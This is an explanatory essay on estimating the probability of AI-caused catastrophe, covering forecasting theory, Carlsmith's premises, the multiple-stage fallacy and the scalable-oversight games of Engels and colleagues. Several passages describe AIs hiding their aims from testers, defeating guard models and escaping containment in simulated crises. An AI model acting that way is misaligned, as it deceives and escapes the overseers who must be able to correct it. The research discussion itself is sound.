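During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, though nobody would have been left to pay him. A ticket that pays $100 only if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its buyer, so she should pay almost nothing for it whether she puts the risk at 1% or 90%. If the ticket instead pays $100 when humanity survives, she should pay nearly $100 however worried she is, because she loses her stake only in futures where she has no use for money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* explains that a betting price may measure the chance that the event happens and the prize gets paid.

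Paying in advance gets around part of the problem. Someone relaxed about AI could give a worried friend $90 today, and the friend would repay $100 in ten years if they are both still alive. Ignoring ordinary interest and other causes of death, the deal is fair if the risk of AI killing them in that time is 10%. But the difference between $90 and $100 is only about 1% a year, which people's other reasons for borrowing and lending could easily hide.

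Forecasts of human extinction can't be usefully scored either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his studies of expert prediction, made forecasters accountable by having them define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the event is the death of all humans. Anyone alive to score the forecasts will find that the event has not happened, so the best score always goes to whoever gave the lowest probability, even if a higher one was a fair reading of the evidence.

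A credence can still be defined as the price a person would consider fair for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, supposing payment could be guaranteed. Someone who is 10% sure of extinction is then as sure of it as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. These comparisons explain what the number means, but nobody can use them to check whether it is accurate.

### The case against quoting P(doom)

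Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the most thorough version of the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that one-off events can have probabilities, but argue that the estimates for extinction by AI have so little support that governments should not act on them. They write that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by appealing to past cases, a theory, or her own judgement, and that none of these works here.

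Insurers price a driver's policy from the accident records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. No class is the single correct one, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events leave more room for choice. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI has far less precedent than even these events, because no past case shows whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

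A good theory can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to how often large ones happen. Physicists can estimate, partly from nuclear test data, how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are much shakier, and the result wouldn't show whether people could control such a system.

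That leaves the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions gives the public no reason to trust it, just as a forecaster who calls elections correctly earns no credibility when she announces that aliens are about to land. They also describe two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. She therefore overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she is the worse forecaster under a common logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

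A track record therefore can't settle whether a risk is 1% or one in a million. It could help much more with a dispute between 10% and 50%, because if a forecaster said 50% whenever the truth was 10%, the error would be clear within a couple of dozen questions. For figures as large as Hubinger's, the objection depends mainly on whether skill at predicting elections carries over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments need more than someone's hunch about the risk to justify restrictive policies. People burdened by a ban on releasing models openly, for example, can reasonably demand an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

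Jake Gold, who builds computing infrastructure for AI, is more concerned about how people interpret the number. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) expects that when Anthropic's head of alignment science says 10%, most people will hear an expert estimate like those of epidemiologists during the COVID pandemic. But the epidemiologists had populations to study and earlier outbreaks to compare. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls such AI estimates "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold wants researchers to leave them out and explain publicly how AI could go wrong.

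The wide spread of the estimates is another reason to distrust them. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* asks readers to imagine a room of cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. Most of those doctors must be badly wrong. But their disagreement is no reason to tell the patient he is fine, and it doesn't show which doctor to believe.

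Harford's complaint would hold even if the number were right. Planners at a mainframe manufacturer once forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast could have left them not knowing what to build. When two people agree on 10%, one may be picturing a sudden attack and the other a slow handover of power, which call for different precautions. This is a good reason to ask for an explanation along with the number, though not necessarily to drop the number.

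Without numbers, very different odds can get the same description. Alexander points out that it is "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy. A researcher who warns that AI "could" kill everyone may mean a 1% chance or a 60% chance. But figures don't guarantee understanding. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%.

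### Choosing a reference class

Alan Hájek, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on probability, illustrates the reference class problem with his own chance of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of men, non-smokers, philosophy professors and people with two vowels in their surname, and the share who live to 80 probably differs among them. The reference classes available for superintelligence give estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds.

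One way to estimate the risk from superintelligence is to treat it as a typical new technology. Somebody who lists a thousand major inventions, none of which killed everyone, might put the chance that the next one will at about one in a thousand. The list is slightly biased, because nobody would have survived to include an invention that did. Alexander agrees that the record justifies starting with a low probability, but he adds that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so it isn't a typical invention.

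The risk looks much larger if building superintelligence is like meeting a more capable species. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a study in which people worried about AI gave weight to cases where a more intelligent species had driven a less intelligent one extinct, while sceptics gave more weight to how slowly sweeping changes tend to happen. Even if we compare AI to a more capable species, the estimate depends on which species we count. Every other human species has died out, but most mammal species that have lived alongside us have survived. These cases also differ from AI in that none of the extinct species had designed the one that displaced it.

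Engineering projects, as a reference class, give an answer somewhere in between. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes failures by highly skilled teams. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers' model neglected what one form of lithium would do. An Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 because of a leftover piece of code. But failure rates depend on how mature a field is. Early bridges, for example, collapsed far more often than later ones. Anyone who uses this class has to judge how mature alignment research is and how often a failure would kill everyone instead of only ruining the project.

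A person who can't choose among the classes could take a weighted average of their risks. Say she gives 50% of the weight to the technology class, with a risk of 0.1%, 30% to engineering, with a risk of 5%, and 20% to species, with a risk of 50%. The average is about 11.6%, and 10 percentage points of that come from the species class. Shifting 10 percentage points of weight from technology to species raises the average to about 16.5%.

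Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no count of past cases produces this answer. It depends almost entirely on a judgement about how much a superintelligence would resemble a rival species, which people were already arguing about before anyone started counting. But the exercise does show what else someone must believe to hold a given estimate. On these figures, someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% can give the species comparison a weight of at most one in five hundred.

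### Deciding without an agreed number

Everyone, including the critics, still has to decide what to do about AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) draws a parallel with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large trials to draw on either. The paper argues that when doing nothing is only one of the options, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities because they have nothing better.

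Ramsey observed that every decision is in a sense a bet, and we can often work out the odds it implies. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that costs 50. If the risk is p, the precaution saves 0.5 × 50 × p, or 25p, on average, which exceeds its cost when p is above 4%. A government that weighs only these costs and declines the precaution is acting as if the risk were below 4%, even if it has never stated a probability.

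This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the government's choice implies only that the risk is on one side of 4%. The choice doesn't require a point estimate or give the public a reason to believe the risk is on that side. But the reply does count against Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their blog, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, which may be a sound principle of government but isn't evidence that the risk is low.

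Another reply is to test forecasters on disasters that leave survivors. Harford describes a project, involving Tetlock, in which AI forecasters give odds on harms that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar check for any estimate that also predicts smaller, more common disasters. The method suits asteroids because the same physics covers small and large impacts.

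Extrapolating from small harms to large ones may not work as well for AI. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has killed too few people to establish a good trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems, not the ones people fear. A superintelligence that behaved well until it could take control would have a reassuring record until then. Small harms are probably more useful for judging forecasters. Someone who keeps predicting deadly accidents that never happen doesn't understand very well how AI fails, so her estimate of the odds of extinction deserves less weight.

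### Knightian uncertainty and ranges

The critics' terms come from the economist Frank Knight. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) reserves "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and uses "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. In Knight's terms, superintelligence involves uncertainty, unlike roulette, which involves risk.

Someone who takes this distinction strictly looks for actions that turn out tolerably in every future she can think of, such as reversible steps, instead of weighting outcomes by their probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to governments is close to this. But this approach gives no guidance when every option could go badly. Building superintelligence might kill everyone, and refusing to build it might leave people to die of diseases it would have cured. She could try to avoid the worst possible outcome, but that would rule out building superintelligence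 even if the danger were remote. It would also rule out much else, since an inventive person can connect almost any action to a catastrophe. To set aside the far-fetched catastrophes, she needs some idea of which ones are likely.

Imprecise probability represents an opinion with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold an exact view. A standard example is an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third, but the members' answers for blue range from zero to two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability explains both choices, because the first implies that red is likelier than blue and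 the second implies the reverse. The usual explanation is that these people prefer known odds.

If an action is best at every probability in a person's range, she should take it. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and halves the risk of losing 50, so it is worth buying when the risk is above 4%. If her range for the risk is 5 to 30%, she should buy it and has no need to narrow the range. If her range is 1 to 30%, buying is best at some probabilities but not others, so she needs a further rule. One cautious rule is to pick the option with the lowest worst-case expected cost. That cost is 0.3 × 50 = 15 without the precaution and 1 + 0.15 × 50 = 8.5 with it, so under this rule she should buy it.

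A range can also be too wide. Suppose researchers make a discovery that is ten times as likely if superintelligence would be catastrophic as if it would not. This moves a range of 1 to 50% to about 9 to 91%, but leaves a range of 0 to 100% unchanged, because updating every probability in it still gives every value from 0 to 100%. Someone who sincerely thinks the risk could be anything therefore has an opinion that no evidence can change, so a range this wide seems a poor way to express modesty.

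Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests separately asking experts how much they don't know. He imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden ones. The visible star justifies a confidence of at least 1/6 that a star will come up, which he calls Belief. The two blanks limit that confidence to at most 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. Most people would probably give a probability of 1/3, and neither limit can be worked out from that number alone.

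An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% could be well informed and assign 25% of her certainty to catastrophe and 75% to its absence. Or she could assign 0.1% to catastrophe, 0.3% to its absence and the other 99.6% to ignorance. The ratio is the same in both cases, so the 25% figure alone doesn't show how much she knows. Lohn concedes that his measures also try to "quantify the unknowable". But asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side would answer much of Gold's complaint, because listeners would be less likely to mistake a guess for a measurement.

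### Allowing for a flawed argument

Some people give figures very close to 0 or 100% because they have an argument that seems to settle the matter. Ord and colleagues point out that such a figure is really a conditional probability. A report that puts a disaster at one in a billion is giving its probability on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

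P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Say an engineer argues that a new AI system carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. Her colleagues see a 1% chance that her argument has a serious flaw, and think the risk would be 10% if it does. The total risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that her argument is flawed. If a second, independent argument for the same conclusion had a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be only 0.1%, and the total risk would fall to about one in ten thousand.

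A 1% chance of a serious flaw is a fair assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if they all received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers never meet the standard for retraction. They also discuss a key analysis in the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which put the risk that the collider would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The analysis took around 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

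The collider's safety argument had a gap. It relied on the Earth and the stars having survived similar natural collisions, but anyone able to make the argument must live on a planet that survived, however rare such planets are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, so the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed matters as much as the chance that it is flawed.

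Forecasts of near-certain failure need the same correction in the other direction. Suppose an argument gives a 99% probability that superintelligence would end in catastrophe. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 20% in that case, the overall risk is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or about 83%. Catastrophe is still likely, but the chance of avoiding it has risen from 1% to about 17%. Estimates in the middle move much less. With a 1% chance of a flaw and the same 20% risk if there is one, an estimate of 10% becomes 10.1%.

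Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model can't be used to calculate the probability that it is wrong, so the corrected figure is also a guess. Ord and colleagues agree that the inputs are very uncertain and apply the same doubt to their own method. In one of their examples, the method raises a one-in-a-billion estimate to one in a million. Someone who thinks the method has only a 10% chance of being right should still raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

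Extreme estimates require great confidence in the arguments behind them. LeCun puts P(doom) below 0.01%. If the risk would be 10% without his argument, he can allow at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. Yampolskiy puts P(doom) above 99.9%. If the risk would be 20% without his argument, he can allow at most about a 1 in 800 chance that it is flawed. The 10% and 20% are rough guesses, and either man could reject them. For example, if LeCun regards AI as an ordinary technology with a 0.1% risk before he makes any special argument, he can accept a 10% chance that his argument is flawed and keep his estimate.

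## Estimates built from a chain of steps

When a question is too big to answer directly, people often split it into smaller ones. For superintelligence, this means listing the things that would have to happen on the way to a catastrophe, giving each a probability, and multiplying. The rule behind the method is exact. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier events in the chain have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 50% chance on Saturday and a 50% chance on Sunday. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of rain on both days, which is correct only if the two days are independent. But wet weather tends to last. If rain on Saturday raises the chance for Sunday to 80%, the chance of rain on both days is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Ignoring this kind of dependence across five or six steps can change an estimate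 several times over.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives one influential estimate of this kind. It considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, which beats people at nearly everything. Carlsmith worries that a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. His estimate covers the period up to 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live that long.

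| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
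| This goes on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. The two 40% estimates lower it the most. One reflects his uncertainty about how hard it would be to build a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, though he expected a fully aligned system to be very hard to build. Ordinary testing would expose many faults, and a system would need a rather particular set of motives to deceive its testers. The other 40% reflects the large gap between $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human control. A world that had just suffered such losses might still manage to keep control.

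The estimate leaves out catastrophes caused by people misusing AI, and it covers only those in which all six premises are true. Somebody might, for example, accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody thought was attractive to use. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, so his 5% is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI.

He also warns readers not to put much weight on the number. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. Raising each of six premises from 46% to 86% is enough to move the product across that range.

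In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, but small increases in the probabilities of the premises are enough to double the old total. Raising both 65s to 75%, the 80% to 92%, and both 40s to 46% gives 10.4%. A reader who now takes it for granted that people can build such systems and have strong reasons to do so gets 9.9% without changing the other four figures. She should probably change those too, because one of Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that alignment might not be so hard was that fifty years is a long time to make progress. If the systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had much less time.

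### Five safeguards

The same arithmetic can also support optimism. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In a review, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog replied that several things could prevent the disaster, and that all of them would have to fail for it to happen. If there are five safeguards and each is 90% likely to fail, the chance that all five fail is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. If each is 80% likely to fail, the chance is about 33%.

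Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, sets out the reviewer's own figures in a long rebuttal. The reviewer sees a 10% chance that people never build AI capable of seizing power. If they do build it, he gives a 70% chance that ordinary training, which rewards a model for responses people like, will make it safe enough. If that fails, he sees a 70% chance that researchers find better methods in time. If they don't, there is a 60% chance that the AIs do something alarming enough for governments to shut them down and ban them. And if nobody stops them, there is a 20% chance that they can't defeat humanity anyway. The risk of catastrophe is then

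0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6%.

This is the risk from misaligned AI alone. The reviewer puts the risk of people using AI to cause a catastrophe at another 8%, so his total is closer to 10%. He considers even 2.6% an appalling risk.

Most of his optimism comes from the two alignment stages. Together they give a 91% chance that somebody aligns the AI, either through ordinary training or with better methods. If that chance were 50% and his other estimates stayed the same, the risk would be 14.4%.

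### Failures with a common cause

The 59% is correct only if each safeguard is still 90% likely to fail once the others have failed. But the safeguards share weaknesses. An AI that is good at hiding its aims could keep them through ordinary training, pass the tests researchers use to check their better methods, and avoid doing anything alarming until nobody can shut it down.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is an 80% chance that the problem is hard, so that each safeguard fails 99% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is easy, so that each fails 54% of the time. Someone who doesn't know which is true should still say that any one safeguard is 90% likely to fail, because 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.9. But the chance that all five fail is

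0.8 × 0.99<sup>5</sup> + 0.2 × 0.54<sup>5</sup> = 0.77.

The chance that all five safeguards fail rises from 59% to 77%, although each safeguard's own chance of failing hasn't changed. If the problem is hard, all five fail 95% of the time.

The multiplication rule also gives 77%, provided that she uses the right conditional probabilities instead of 90% for all five safeguards. If the first safeguard fails, that is some evidence that the problem is hard, so she should raise her probability that the second will fail from 90% to 93.6%. The probabilities for the remaining three, each assuming that all the earlier ones failed, are 95.9%, 97.2% and 98.0%, and all five multiply to 77%.

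The reviewer answers that each of his figures already assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. If so, his multiplication is sound, and the remaining question is whether the figures are reasonable. Harms doubts that the reviewer imagined himself in those later situations. One of the reviewer's reasons for expecting better methods to work is that researchers can shape an AI's drives by rewarding it. But ordinary training works the same way, and by that point in the chain it has already failed.

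Someone persuaded by this might cut the chance that better methods arrive in time from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 30%. The risk would then be 9.1%, three and a half times the reviewer's figure.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%.

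By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied only 25% for the two that remained. But a candidate who has survived four stages that a weak one would have lost is probably not weak. *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low estimate in advance may have been reasonable. Giving 50% to each of the first four stages and 75% to the last two together would have produced an estimate of 4.7%, still low but about three times what Silver's figures gave.

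Harms lists three parts to the fallacy. People don't adjust their other estimates enough after assuming that a stage has gone one way. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Harms shows that avoiding extreme probabilities can also exaggerate a danger. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it every year. Someone asked for the chance of surviving a particular year in the 2090s might think 99% is a suitably modest answer. But a 99% chance for each of a hundred years gives only a 37% chance of surviving them all, and so a 63% chance that everyone dies.

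These problems don't make the method invalid, and a single overall guess has faults too. Carlsmith points out that a short argument can hide how many assumptions it depends on. Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that someone can later revive them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that he wanted it to work, and that he had fixed the probability at which he would sign up before he built his model. He defends step-by-step estimates because he thinks going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do.

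Harms accuses the reviewer of something close to the planning fallacy. Safety also needs many things to go right. For a shutdown to save humanity, an AI has to do something frightening, people have to notice, they have to join forces against it, they have to win, and they have to keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%. To reach the reviewer's 60%, each step needs a chance of slightly more than 90%. His hope for better alignment methods also depends on several things going right. Researchers have to find the methods in time, and every developer whose AI matters has to use them, even if they are expensive and a rival is close behind.

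Harms's count is open to his own objection, however. Governments that join forces against a dangerous AI would probably also keep a ban in place. If all five conditions depended entirely on how seriously governments took the danger, they could all be met or missed together, in which case the chance of all five would be 80% instead of 33%. The reviewer's 60% lies between these figures, so Harms has shown that it needs a defence, but not that it is wrong.

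An estimate can therefore depend on whether the person making it lists the conditions for disaster or the conditions for safety. One check is to do both and see whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. Carlsmith did this in an appendix, and also tried a shorter argument with three premises, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to 4.6%. The answers agreed, though he admits the test was weak because he was already used to his six premises.

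Harms would reduce the reviewer's chain to two possibilities: people might not build superintelligence, or it might turn out fine if they do. Having fewer steps makes the fallacy less likely, but whether superintelligence would turn out fine is the question people hoped to answer by breaking it into steps.

### Levels of difficulty

Another way to handle failures with a common cause is to estimate the cause itself. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a chart of how hard alignment might be. At one level it is about as hard as inventing the steam engine, and at a higher one as hard as the Apollo programme. Near the top, it is about as hard as solving P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

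To get an overall estimate, a person gives each level a probability, multiplies it by the chance of success at that level, and adds up the results:

P(success) = sum over levels of P(level) × P(success|level).

Here is an example with invented figures.

| Level | P(level) | P(success\|level) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Apollo | 45% | 50% | 22.5% |
| P versus NP | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
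| Total | 100% | | 59% |

The hard and easy problems in the five-safeguards example were a two-level version of this sum. Separating the levels helps show where people disagree. Suppose two people agree on every figure in the column for success at a given level. One assigns the levels probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, from easiest to hardest, and arrives at an 80% chance of success. The other assigns them 10%, 40% and 50% and arrives at 32%. They could agree about what researchers are capable of and differ only about how hard the problem is.

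The sum also shows where extra effort would help most. With the figures in the table, raising the chance of success at the Apollo level from 50% to 70% adds 9 percentage points to the total. Removing all remaining risk at the steam-engine level adds 4, and doubling the chance of success at the P versus NP level adds less than 1. The Apollo level matters most because it is fairly likely and its outcome is uncertain.

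Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose 10% set off the argument about motives, uses Olah's scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). If developers only have to train away faults that they can easily detect, he places the problem at the steam-engine level or below. He thinks the Apollo level is still very possible and that researchers have seen little evidence against it. He is somewhat sceptical of the P versus NP level, though he thinks the truth could be close to it. (He also gives separate probabilities for several ways in which training might go wrong.)

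The table gives even the easiest level only a 90% chance of success. Hubinger agrees that people could fail there, although he doesn't expect them to and says it would be particularly embarrassing. Early steam engines illustrate how it might happen. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. The vehicle reportedly had no brakes, which pumps had never needed, and is said to have run into a wall. Similarly, alignment methods that work on a weaker model might lack something that only a superintelligence requires. Engineers could rebuild a steam carriage after a crash, but people might not get a second attempt after building a misaligned superintelligence.

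Success at the easiest level also depends on how companies behave. A company that knew how to align its system might skip some of the work for fear that a competitor would finish first. The chance of success at each level is therefore partly a forecast of how people will behave, so someone who is certain that alignment is an easy scientific problem could still put the risk at 10%.

### Compton's odds

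All these figures are judgements. Some researchers would like to replace them with measurements, following the example of Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb. Before the first test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, scientists considered whether the explosion might be hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air. If the reaction spread, it would destroy the Earth.

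In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In it, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call the story apocryphal in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* and put the figure at three in 100,000, which is ten times larger than Buck's. Published versions of this standard example of a careful risk calculation therefore differ by a factor of up to 90.

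The physicists who studied the problem didn't treat it as a matter of odds. A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists showed that burning air would always lose more energy as radiation than the reactions released, so the fire could not sustain itself. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, later wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." His claim assumes that the theory and the calculations were right, and the Castle Bravo test, nine years after Trinity, showed that bomb designers could be badly wrong about what would burn. But the physicists had a theory that covered the question, and three in a million looks more like the highest risk Compton would accept than a result anyone derived from that theory.

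### Contests between weaker and stronger AIs

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release superintelligence. He and his co-authors use the term "Compton constant" for the probability that such a system escapes human control. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He hopes that if several companies calculated the constant and agreed on it, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

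*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which Tegmark co-wrote, tries to measure one part of the problem. In scalable oversight, a weaker AI that people trust supervises a stronger one that they don't yet trust. In the nested version, each AI that passes supervision then supervises a still stronger one, up to superintelligence. Every step has to work, so the steps' probabilities of success multiply.

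Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, with one side as a guard and the other as its opponent. One was a party game in which players try to identify a secret enemy, and another was a debate with the guard as judge. In the other two, the guard looked for hidden faults in computer code or tried to contain an AI in a simulated crisis at a fictional company. They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If the guard's rating in a game is E<sub>G</sub> and its opponent's is E<sub>H</sub>, then

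P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one time in eleven.

They then related skill at each game to general ability, which they took from a public leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assumed that a model needs some minimum ability to play at all, and that its rating then rises in a straight line with general ability until it can't improve further, as when someone plays noughts and crosses perfectly. The slopes differed between games. In the debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did hardly any better. In the game with hidden faults, extra ability helped the opponent more than the guard.

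Whether a chain of supervisors helps depends on how much the game favours either side when both players are equally capable. Suppose first that it favours neither. A guard facing an AI 400 points above it has a 9% chance of winning. Inserting an AI halfway between them creates two contests with gaps of 200 points, and the guard in each has a 24% chance of winning. The chance that both guards win is about 6%, so the extra step makes things worse.

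If the game favours the guard so strongly that it beats an equally capable opponent ten times out of eleven, the guard has a 50% chance against an AI 400 points above it. With two steps, each contest has a 76% chance of success and the chance that both succeed is 58%, so the chain helps. With three steps, the chance for each contest rises to 82%, but the chance that all three succeed falls to 56%, because each added contest is another chance to fail.

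Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each of their four games. With a gap of 400 points between the first guard and the final AI, the chance that oversight succeeds was 51.7% in the debates, 13.5% in the party game, 10.0% in the search for hidden faults and 9.4% in the simulated crisis. These rates fall further as the final AI becomes stronger. Even the debate result is not very encouraging, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

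The chance of losing control grows if people run the same risk repeatedly. If a new attempt at oversight starts every year and each has a 10% chance of ending in permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after about six and a half years. If the risk each time is 1%, this takes 69 years. But this calculation assumes that each year's outcome is independent of the others. If there is instead a 10% chance that the method never works and a 90% chance that it always does, the chance of keeping control for fifty years is 90%, compared with about 0.5% if the outcomes are independent. The risk on the first attempt is 10% in both cases, and the results differ only because of whether the failures share a cause.

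### Does a 90% risk follow?

The Guardian reports that Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Two of the four games give similar numbers, with oversight failing 90.0% of the time in the search for hidden faults and 90.6% in the simulated crisis. But these results don't imply a 90% risk of losing control of superintelligence. Engels and colleagues leave estimating the Compton constant to future work with more realistic tests.

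In the three games where oversight did worst, the experimenters had instructed the stronger model to defeat the guard. The failure rates are therefore conditional on an AI that tries to escape supervision. Losing a game is also different from losing control for good, because people might discover the failure and recover. A fuller estimate needs at least three figures:

P(loss of control) = P(AI tries) × P(oversight fails|AI tries) × P(no recovery|oversight fails).

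If there is a 30% chance that a superintelligence would try, a 90% chance that oversight then fails, and a 50% chance that people fail to recover, the risk is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 13.5%. For the total to exceed 90%, the three probabilities would have to average about 97%. The games provide evidence about only one of these probabilities.

Engels and colleagues measured only single contests and calculated the results for chains from them, assuming that the steps are independent and that the straight-line trends in their results continue beyond the strongest models they tested. But a fault that one supervisor misses might make the next supervisor less reliable. The models they tested were released in April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since overtaken them. In the simulated crisis, a third AI narrated the events and judged whether the AI trying to escape had succeeded, and a model that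 can describe an escape plan might not be able to carry it out.

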